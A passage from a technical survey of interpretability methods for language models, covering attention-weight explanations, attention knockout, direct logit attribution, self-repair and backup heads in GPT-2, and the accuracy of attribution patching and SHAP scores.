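Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original, TVD measures the distance between their outputs, KL measures how much their attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. All four datasets kept for this test had adversaries whose F1 was within 0.01 of the original's. Their weights differed from the original's by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.4 to 0.5, where the maximum is 0.69. A model can therefore learn alternative weights, but on most datasets the resulting outputs match the original's less closely than the search on single texts had suggested.

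In their last test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word alone. It did well with the original weights and usually badly with an adversary's:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

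The original weights evidently carry information about which words matter for the task, but it is less clear whether they explain the original model's answers. An adversary's encoder may have moved the information about "superb" to the hidden state at another word. The adversary's weights would then be right for its own hidden states but useless to a model that reads each word alone.

### The claim as an intervention

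Part of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, which identifies the inputs responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers only want a plausible one, an account that makes sense to people, and that adversarial weights are no objection to that. They agree that these weights should concern readers who want the one faithful account.

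Overwriting the weights is the right way to test the claim that other weights would have changed the output. It doesn't matter that the model would never compute the new weights itself, because an intervention by definition cuts a variable off from its usual causes. Shuffling the weights shows that for many texts the output hardly depends on which positions get the large ones. One reason may be that the hidden states resemble one another, as Mohankumar and colleagues observed in such models. For example, if every $v_t$ were 2, the logit would be 2 for any set of attention weights.

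The adversarial search is weaker evidence against this claim because it shows only that one alternative set of weights leaves the output unchanged. In the invented review, those weights keep the logit at 0.5, but putting all the weight on "slow" lowers it to −1. Under Woodward's minimal requirement, one change to the weights that changes the output is enough to make them a cause of it.

To test a claim about the word "waste", we would instead delete or replace the word and let the encoder recompute every hidden state. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is strongest against the claim that an adversarial heatmap describes the trained model as well as the original does, because the model computed only the original weights. Researchers still dispute whether the original weights are a good guide to the words the model relies on. Bastings and Filippova describe how Pruthi and colleagues trained models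 to give very little weight to certain words while still relying on them. Such models are unusual, but because they exist, a low weight alone doesn't establish that a word is unused.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, use Woodward's account to argue more broadly that attention cannot provide causal explanations at all. They argue that an edit to the weights can't be "surgical", because attention is one part of a large system whose other variables the experimenter cannot hold constant. That seems wrong for these classifiers, because the hidden states come before the attention layer and Jain and Wallace did hold them fixed. Single weights are still a problem, because the weights must sum to 1. Lowering one raises others, so its measured effect depends on how the removed share is redistributed.

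Bastings and Filippova recommend input saliency methods instead, because they follow the whole computation from word to output. These methods are better suited to questions about words, but have the problems with baselines and signs described earlier.

### Including what the weight is applied to

Each attention head in a transformer computes the sum $\sum_j\alpha_j f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector at that position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of $\alpha_j f(x_j)$ instead of $\alpha_j$ alone. BERT puts large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet an earlier study had found that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors at separators tend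 to be shorter where the weights are larger (rank correlation −0.69), so the product is small.

A vector's length still doesn't measure its effect on the answer, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the output. A large weight on a near-zero vector can also matter. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) studies a trained model in which some positions need no contribution from attention. Those positions put 99.29% of their weight on the first token, whose vector is close to zero, and replacing that vector with an ordinary one greatly changed the output. The weight is useful because it keeps the other tokens out of the sum, as the weight on "film" does in the invented review.

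### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Much current work cuts attention between particular tokens and measures how the answer changes. Geva and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called attention knockout. In chosen layers, the researcher sets the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the weight becomes zero and the remaining weights sum to one. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applies the method to factual questions in GPT-2 and in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. In all the models tested, cutting the last token off from the subject of the question in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer.

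The disturbance itself could also cause a drop of this kind. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which suppresses attention to whole sentences of a model's reasoning, warns that this makes the model process information unlike anything in its training. Researchers therefore need control cuts. For example, *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compares cutting the link between an item and its associated identity with cutting the link between the item and another identity, and also tests random heads.

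Researchers can raise attention weights as well as remove them. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Predictions by GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model hardly changed. But the increase was small in absolute terms (from 0.0112 to 0.0139 per token in LLaMA), and they confirmed it only at short distances, whereas the null results are for longer ones.

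In the most detailed recent test, *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a transformer text classifier with 421 million parameters. Laya chooses among answer options, each with a name and a description, and reads each option's score from a marker token placed before the name and description. To see which part the model follows, they moved each name onto another option's description. They used two types of question to choose 4 of the 28 layers for blocking, then tested those layers on two other types. The table shows results for a version they had fine-tuned.

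| Attention blocked in layers 14 to 17 | Follows the moved name | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its option's name | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its option's description | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the question | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Marker to the text | 76.2% | 90.3% |

The controls make it unlikely that blocking simply disrupts the model. The moved names were necessary because the original name and the description point to the same answer, so blocking either one has almost no effect (right-hand column). A researcher who tested only ordinary questions could have concluded that the model ignores the names.

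Khan and colleagues also compared these effects with the attention weights. Across groups of four layers, the weight on an option's own name correlated fairly well with the effect of blocking it (rank correlation 0.73, from 13 overlapping groups). Across the 448 single heads, the weight was uncorrelated with the effect of ablating the head (0.01). The second comparison is imperfect because ablation removes everything a head does, and other heads may carry the same information.

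Khan and colleagues trained another version of the model on examples with shuffled names, and it followed the moved name in 10.9% of the test questions, against 58.8% for the version in the table. Yet the two versions distribute their attention to names across the layers in almost the same way (rank correlation 0.96). When attention to the descriptions was blocked in models trained with shuffled names, they followed the name 56% to 58% of the time. Those models still use information from the names, but the descriptions normally outweigh it. The study used only synthetic questions and one architecture, so the layer numbers may not apply elsewhere.

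## Attention heads that write the answer, and what happens when they are removed

In a language model, attention weights describe what a head reads, but each head also writes a vector into the residual stream. Direct logit attribution scores the head by how far that vector pushes the output towards a given word. The calculation requires one ordinary run of the model and no training. Unlike a heatmap of attention weights, it includes the vectors that the weights multiply. But removing some of the highest-scoring heads can leave the model's answer almost unchanged.

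### Splitting a logit into contributions

Let $c_i$ be the vector that component $i$ writes at the last token, where the components are the attention heads, the MLPs and the token's initial embedding. The final residual vector is the sum of all the $c_i$. The model divides this sum by a normalisation factor $\sigma$, which grows with the vector's length, and multiplies the result by a fixed vector $w_t$ for each possible next token $t$. Leaving out a constant, the difference between the logits of two tokens $A$ and $B$ is

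$$\ell_A-\ell_B=\frac{(w_A-w_B)\cdot\sum_i c_i}{\sigma}=\sum_i\frac{(w_A-w_B)\cdot c_i}{\sigma}$$

Each term of the last sum is the direct logit attribution of one component. The split is exact if $\sigma$ comes from the same run.

Suppose the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 2. One head adds 2 to this difference, a later head that counteracts it subtracts 1, a third head adds 0, and everything else adds 1. If we removed the first head's contribution and nothing else changed, the difference would be 0. But later heads read the residual stream, so their contributions may change too. The second head may now add 0 instead of subtracting 1, and the third may add 0.8. The difference would then be 1.8, and the model would still answer "Mary".

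*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the two calculations in causal terms. Direct logit attribution gives a head's direct effect, which is the change in the logit if the head's output became zero while every other component and $\sigma$ kept their values. Removing the head and letting the rest of the model respond gives its total effect. In the example, the direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.2. The score of 2 correctly describes the sum but is wrong as a prediction of what the model would do without the head, because the sum contains no information about how later components would respond.

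### The heads that copy the name

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The task, which they called indirect object identification, is to complete the sentence with the name that has appeared only once, here Mary. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56.

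To find the heads that affect the output directly, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and blocked the change from passing through other heads. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect. These "name movers" attend mostly to the correct name and copy what they attend to. When they were fed name tokens directly, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two later heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Other heads detect which name is repeated and help keep the name movers from attending to it. The full circuit has 26 heads.

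Wang and colleagues then removed all the name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contain three different names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before now wrote the correct name. The team selected the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, while others copy both names or follow the subject of the sentence.

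In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28 from an original 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each head alone and adding up the effects. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore have underestimated their combined effect.

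Adding the backups to the circuit didn't complete it either. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the results. The two agreed well for random sets. But an automated search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the full model had other ways of doing the task.

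### How much of the loss the model makes up

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

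Researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They expected the resulting drop in the answer's logit (the total effect) to be at least as large as the layer's own contribution to that logit (the direct effect), because removal should also deprive later layers of information they need. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

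Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general training text. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct next token. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. They found self-repair in many later heads of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original direct effect, so that removing a helpful-looking head raised the logit of the correct word.

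Part of the repair needs no response from any other head or MLP. Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor $\sigma'$ and every remaining contribution grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ of 1.02, the change is $0.2-0.51=-0.31$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide because the ratios are noisy.

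Self-repair is not universal. Rushing and Nanda report informally that heads which attend to the previous token and heads which continue repeated sequences don't seem to have backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had identified for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, then repeated the search on the rest of each model and found almost nothing in all four. The search could still have missed a backup spread over many connections.

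### Later heads that erase what an earlier one wrote

Rushing and Nanda trace another part of self-repair to erasure. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one reads that contribution and subtracts $0.7x$. The first component has a direct effect of $x$, but removing it also removes the subtraction, so its total effect is only $0.3x$. They found individual MLP neurons that erase in this way, although different neurons did so on different prompts.

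In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied an extreme case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. They tracked how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream at each later stage. Nearly all of it survived until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote vectors in the opposite direction, together cancelling a median of about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from these six heads, most of the cancellation stopped, so the later heads were responding to the earlier one.

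Direct logit attribution assigns large scores of opposite sign to the writing head and the erasing heads. Across samples of training text, their contributions to the difference between the model's top two predictions had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61% of what the writing head appeared to contribute.

Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which the first head's score is misleadingly high. One ends "either on the top or on the", and the model predicts "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the head favours "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score stayed about the same across 300 samples. They conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to the prediction. The test shows only that the head's push towards "bottom" doesn't depend on the prompt. A constant push could still affect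 the answer, though the erasure experiment is evidence that it mostly doesn't.

This example is one head in GELU-4L, a tiny model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for something similar in seven families of larger models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the one written by the layer just before. The average cosine similarity is about −0.2, so if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern develops during training. Changing the strength of one layer's output also changed how strongly the next layer opposed it, so the next layer is responding to that output. They measured whole layers, not effects on logits, but their result is a reason to distrust direct attribution for any component that isn't close to the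 output. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

### Repair inside one attention head

A single head can also compensate for a change to its own attention. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is $0.5+0.5+0=1$, and the first two positions supply half each.

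If a researcher masks a position, as in attention knockout, the softmax redistributes that position's weight among the remaining positions, mostly to those with the highest scores.

| Change | Weights afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| Mask the first position | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Mask the second position | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Mask both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Set the first weight to 0 without sharing it out | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

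The last row agrees with the split into halves, but the model never leaves weight unassigned in this way. Masking either position alone suggests that neither matters, but masking both removes the whole output. This is another case of overdetermination, and it arises here because the softmax shifts a masked position's weight to the other position.

Gradients miss the effect too. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the attention score $a_j$, the number that goes into the softmax, is

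$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

In the example, the slopes $g$ equal the values 1, 1 and 0. For the first position this gives $0.5\,[\,0.5\,(1-1)+0\,(1-0)\,]=0$. Raising the first score moves weight to the first position from the second, which has the same value, so the output does not change.

Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on thresholds the researchers chose for convenience, but masking the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of masking each one separately. A null result from blocking attention to one position may therefore mean only that another position holds the same information.

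### Standing opposition and dormant backups

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that certain components oppose a signal in every ordinary run, and that removing the signal ends that opposition. On this account, the word "repair" is misleading, because the model does not detect damage and react to it.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal from these neurons in steps. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the ordinary run, $-1$ when the neuron has its value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

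$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

The dose scale also shows a problem with removal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The halfway point is 4, so setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of $-2$. Zero ablation therefore does more than remove the signal, because it pushes the neuron twice as far past the halfway point as the false statement would. Mean and resample ablation give other doses, which vary from prompt to prompt.

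The straight line is good evidence against a switch that turns on only after serious damage. It is weaker evidence that all self-repair is released opposition, because a component with $\text{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-1$ contributes 0 in the ordinary run and 1 when the signal is gone, just as a dormant backup would. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the counts may not generalize to other components.

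Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of response separately on the name task. Let $D$ be the direct contribution that the removed heads supplied, $R$ the reduction in opposition from heads that suppress the leading name, $B$ the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ the effect of normalisation. The harm that reaches the output is

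$$H=D-R-B-N$$

In the opening example, $D=2$, $R=1$, $B=0.8$ and $N=0$, which leaves a harm of 0.2. Removing the ten strongest name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family as GPT-2 small, led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released opposition accounted for 0.32 of that and the other components for 0.51.

How well a model compensates for removed heads varies with its size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, removing enough heads from each to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits and ended slightly above where it started. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38. One reason is that the smallest model has more contributions against the answer that can weaken after the removal, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest. A head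 that looks dispensable in a small model may therefore have a counterpart in a large one that writes just as much but looks essential. McGrath and colleagues found strong repair at 7 billion parameters, on a different task and with whole layers removed, which suggests that size is not the only factor.

Gong and colleagues prove that in the intact model, a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a head that does nothing. To find backups, they therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking picked out the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to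 about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the removal of the name movers.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recommends restoring clean activations in a corrupted run to find every branch when any one of them is enough to produce the answer. This works for branches that are active in the clean run, but it misses a completely dormant backup. Such a backup writes nothing in the clean run, so copying its clean output into the corrupted run restores nothing.

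*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows with constructed cases that two kinds of intervention can differ in effect without any repair. As a simple illustration, suppose two heads each write $+1$ when the answer is "Mary" and $-1$ when it is "John", a constant of $-0.5$ is added, and the model answers "Mary" if the total is positive. On a "Mary" prompt the total is 1.5. Zeroing one head lowers it to 0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching in that head's output from a "John" prompt lowers it to $-0.5$, so the answer changes. Neither edit changes the output of any other component.

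### Choosing between the numbers

The opening example allows at least three answers to how much the first head matters.

| When the first head is removed | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Everything else keeps its original value (direct effect) | 2 |
| The opposing head responds, but the backup stays at 0 | 1 |
| Everything responds (total effect) | 0.2 |

An engineer who wants to delete heads to save computing time needs the total effect, because the deployed model will compensate for the missing heads in the same way. The direct effect shows which components contributed to the final sum. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect and complete self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. It can be both, because the head contributed to the output in the original run even though the model produces the same output without it.

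Holding the backups fixed seems the best choice for explaining how the intact model reached its answer. It corresponds to keeping other variables at their actual values in Halpern and Pearl's theory, which McGrath and colleagues suggest as a way to assign responsibility. In a version of this experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and kept the outputs of the heads their method had identified at their original values. The preference for the correct name dropped sharply.

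The middle row requires deciding which responses count as backup. The opposing head reacts to the first head in every ordinary run, so it seems right to let it respond, whereas the third head contributes only after the removal. In real models, many components do both to some degree. Rushing and Nanda note that on more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed.

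They also argue that the choice often matters little in practice, because a few heads are far more important than the rest and a researcher mapping a circuit only has to identify those. That is reasonable where repair is partial. In GPT-2 small, however, a researcher who ranked groups of heads by total effect would have seen a 5% drop from removing the heads that write the answer, and might have passed over them.

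## Attribution scores for internal components compared with measured effects

Measuring a component's total effect takes an extra run of the model, so a researcher who doesn't know which components matter has to do a run for each one. This is easy for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But each neuron has a separate activation at every token, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion of these activations when a 70-billion-parameter model reads 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients and measure only those that look large. Each estimate is meant to match the result of a specific intervention, so anyone can check it by carrying out that intervention.

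### A linear estimate of activation patching

Let $a$ be a component's activation on one prompt and $a'$ its activation on a contrasting prompt. Let $M(a)$ be the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits, as a function of that activation while the rest of the model runs as usual. Activation patching measures

$$\Delta=M(a')-M(a)$$

With $\delta=a'-a$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives $M(a+\delta)\approx M(a)+\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$, so the estimated effect is

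$$\hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. Apart from its sign, the formula is gradient times input applied inside the network, with the activation from the other prompt as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components, because the backward pass computes the gradient for every activation. For each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching each one separately. Attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other on one prompt, rely on similar linear estimates.

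Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses that researchers then test more rigorously. It works fairly well for small activations, such as one head's output, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

A linear approximation can badly underestimate how much patching changes an attention weight. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is that position's score relative to the others. Suppose $s$ is 6 on the first prompt and −6 on the second. Patching the key lowers the weight from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. The slope at $s=6$ is only about 0.0025 and the score moves by −12, so the gradient estimate is −0.03, less than a thirtieth of the actual change.

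The gradient can also overestimate an effect. At $s=0$ the slope is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that moving to $s=6$ will raise the weight by 1.5. The actual rise is 0.4975, and no attention weight can exceed 1.

### Poor estimates that still find the circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effect of patching each edge in a network, meaning each connection through which one component reads another's output. In a small model that completes Python documentation, these attribution scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2=0.27$).

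The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. That may not be true in general, because the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27}=0.52$, so the estimates and the effects must have almost the same spread, and the low slope mainly reflects scatter. However, the estimates for a few outlying edges were clearly too large. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activations for those edges from one prompt's value to the other's, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

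The same scores were good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest estimates and compared them with circuits that other researchers had found for three tasks. On two of the tasks, this recovered the circuit better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time. Finding a circuit only requires separating large effects from small ones. In the task of completing a sentence with the right name, only six edges outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits are imperfect, so a close match shows only agreement with earlier researchers.

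They also warn against using the KL divergence between the patched and original predictions as the output measure. It is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching then gives every edge a score of zero.

### Components that the gradient misses

A researcher who patches the components with the highest attribution scores will soon find any that don't matter. An important component with a low score is harder to catch, because nobody will test it. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of these false negatives and propose a fix for each.

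One cause is saturated attention, as in the sigmoid example. Recomputing the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, and using the gradient only for the weights' effect on the output, fixes this. In the example, it gives the correct −0.995 instead of −0.03. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, as can happen with self-repair. Its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes $1-0.99=0.01$, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In this example, blocking the later layer raises the estimate to 1, which moves the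 component up the ranking. The averaged score doesn't estimate the total effect, so it's suitable for deciding what to patch but not for reporting how much a component matters.

In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. Blocking layers corrected the scores of three neurons that the plain method had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with indirect effects cancelling most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Because cancellation depends on the prompt, blocking layers is less useful when scores are averaged over many prompts.

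Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for remaining misses. They patch random subsets of the components left off the list and calculate an upper confidence limit on the largest effect among those components.

### The curvature of the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the error through the next term of the Taylor expansion. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$, then

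$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

Computing all of $H$ would be impractical, but the formula uses only the curvature in the direction $\delta$. Differentiating $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ once more gives $H\delta$ and requires one extra backward pass.

This curvature could come from the component itself, for example from a neuron's activation function, or from the layers after it. Zhang and Wang compared the component's own (local) curvature with that of the whole network in three model families. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, larger than those of the uncorrected estimates.

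Zhang and Wang's result doesn't contradict the repair for saturated attention. Kramár and colleagues applied that repair to queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax. Zhang and Wang studied the outputs of heads and neurons, and they left the earlier method out of their comparison because it scores different units.

When the two activations are far apart, one second-order correction may not be enough. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the move from $a$ to $a'$ into steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each step. The results for the sigmoid are as follows.

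| Calculation | Change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | −0.030 |
| Gradient and curvature at the start | −0.206 |
| Gradient and curvature in five steps | −0.991 |
| Actual change | −0.995 |

Five steps with the gradient alone, a coarse version of integrated gradients, would give −0.984, so most of the gain here comes from taking steps. In nine comparisons on real models with equal compute, Zhang and Wang's stepwise method beat integrated gradients twice and tied seven times.

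The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

On Pythia, the patch moved the activations so far that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual questions, even five steps left an error of about 40%, and integrated gradients did no better. The contrasting prompts for these questions contained a random token, which may have moved the activations further than the name swaps used in the name task.

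A user who can't correct every estimate can calculate which ones to distrust. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but only 27th by attribution patching. Its $\tilde R$ was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the estimates it flagged were false positives.

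Researchers can also use the errors in a small sample to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a representative sample of components, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. If five sampled estimates are too low by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2, they raise all the unchecked ones by 0.2, and the size of the largest error doesn't affect the correction. They use the remaining time to patch the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this gave errors 17% to 26% lower than using the same total time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

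The error in a component's estimated effect also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completions, Zhang and colleagues learned each component's typical error from a few prompts and used it to correct the component's estimated average effect on other prompts, which lowered the error by 75% to 79%. The second-order correction did less well on facts, although the models and error measure were different. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that the top-ranked components form a working circuit.

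### SHAP scores for sparse autoencoder features

Attribution patching estimates the effect of the intervention that researchers compare it with, but scores for SAE features often come from a different calculation. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP and two gradient methods on features that might carry the sentiment of film reviews.

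Xie and Al-Moubayed ran sentences from the reviews through GPT-2 small and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn the activations after layer 7 into 32,768 features. They then trained two probes to predict sentiment from these features, one linear and the other a small neural network that received 116 of the features. The attribution methods scored how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. To measure a feature's effect on GPT-2, they raised the feature, converted the features back into activations, and ran the rest of the model. The effect was the change in the logit difference, "wonderful" minus "awful".

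These are the results for the neural-network probe.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input with one another | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| SHAP with the size of the measured effect | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients with the size of the measured effect | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input with the size of the measured effect | 0.20 |
| Each method with the direction of the measured effect | −0.16 to −0.03 |

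The three methods agree with one another much more closely than they agree with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the scores are causally correct. The methods share a baseline and explain the same probe, so they would tend to agree even if the probe had little to do with how GPT-2 works.

The scores explain a probe, while the effects come from the language model. SHAP divides a linear probe's output exactly, but its correlation with effect sizes in GPT-2 was only 0.26. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because people use such scores to draw conclusions about the language model. But the study can't show how well SHAP would do if it explained the "wonderful" minus "awful" difference directly.

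The failure to predict direction has a simpler explanation, at least for the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed score over 2,000 sentences. For a feature with weight $w_j$, this average is

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

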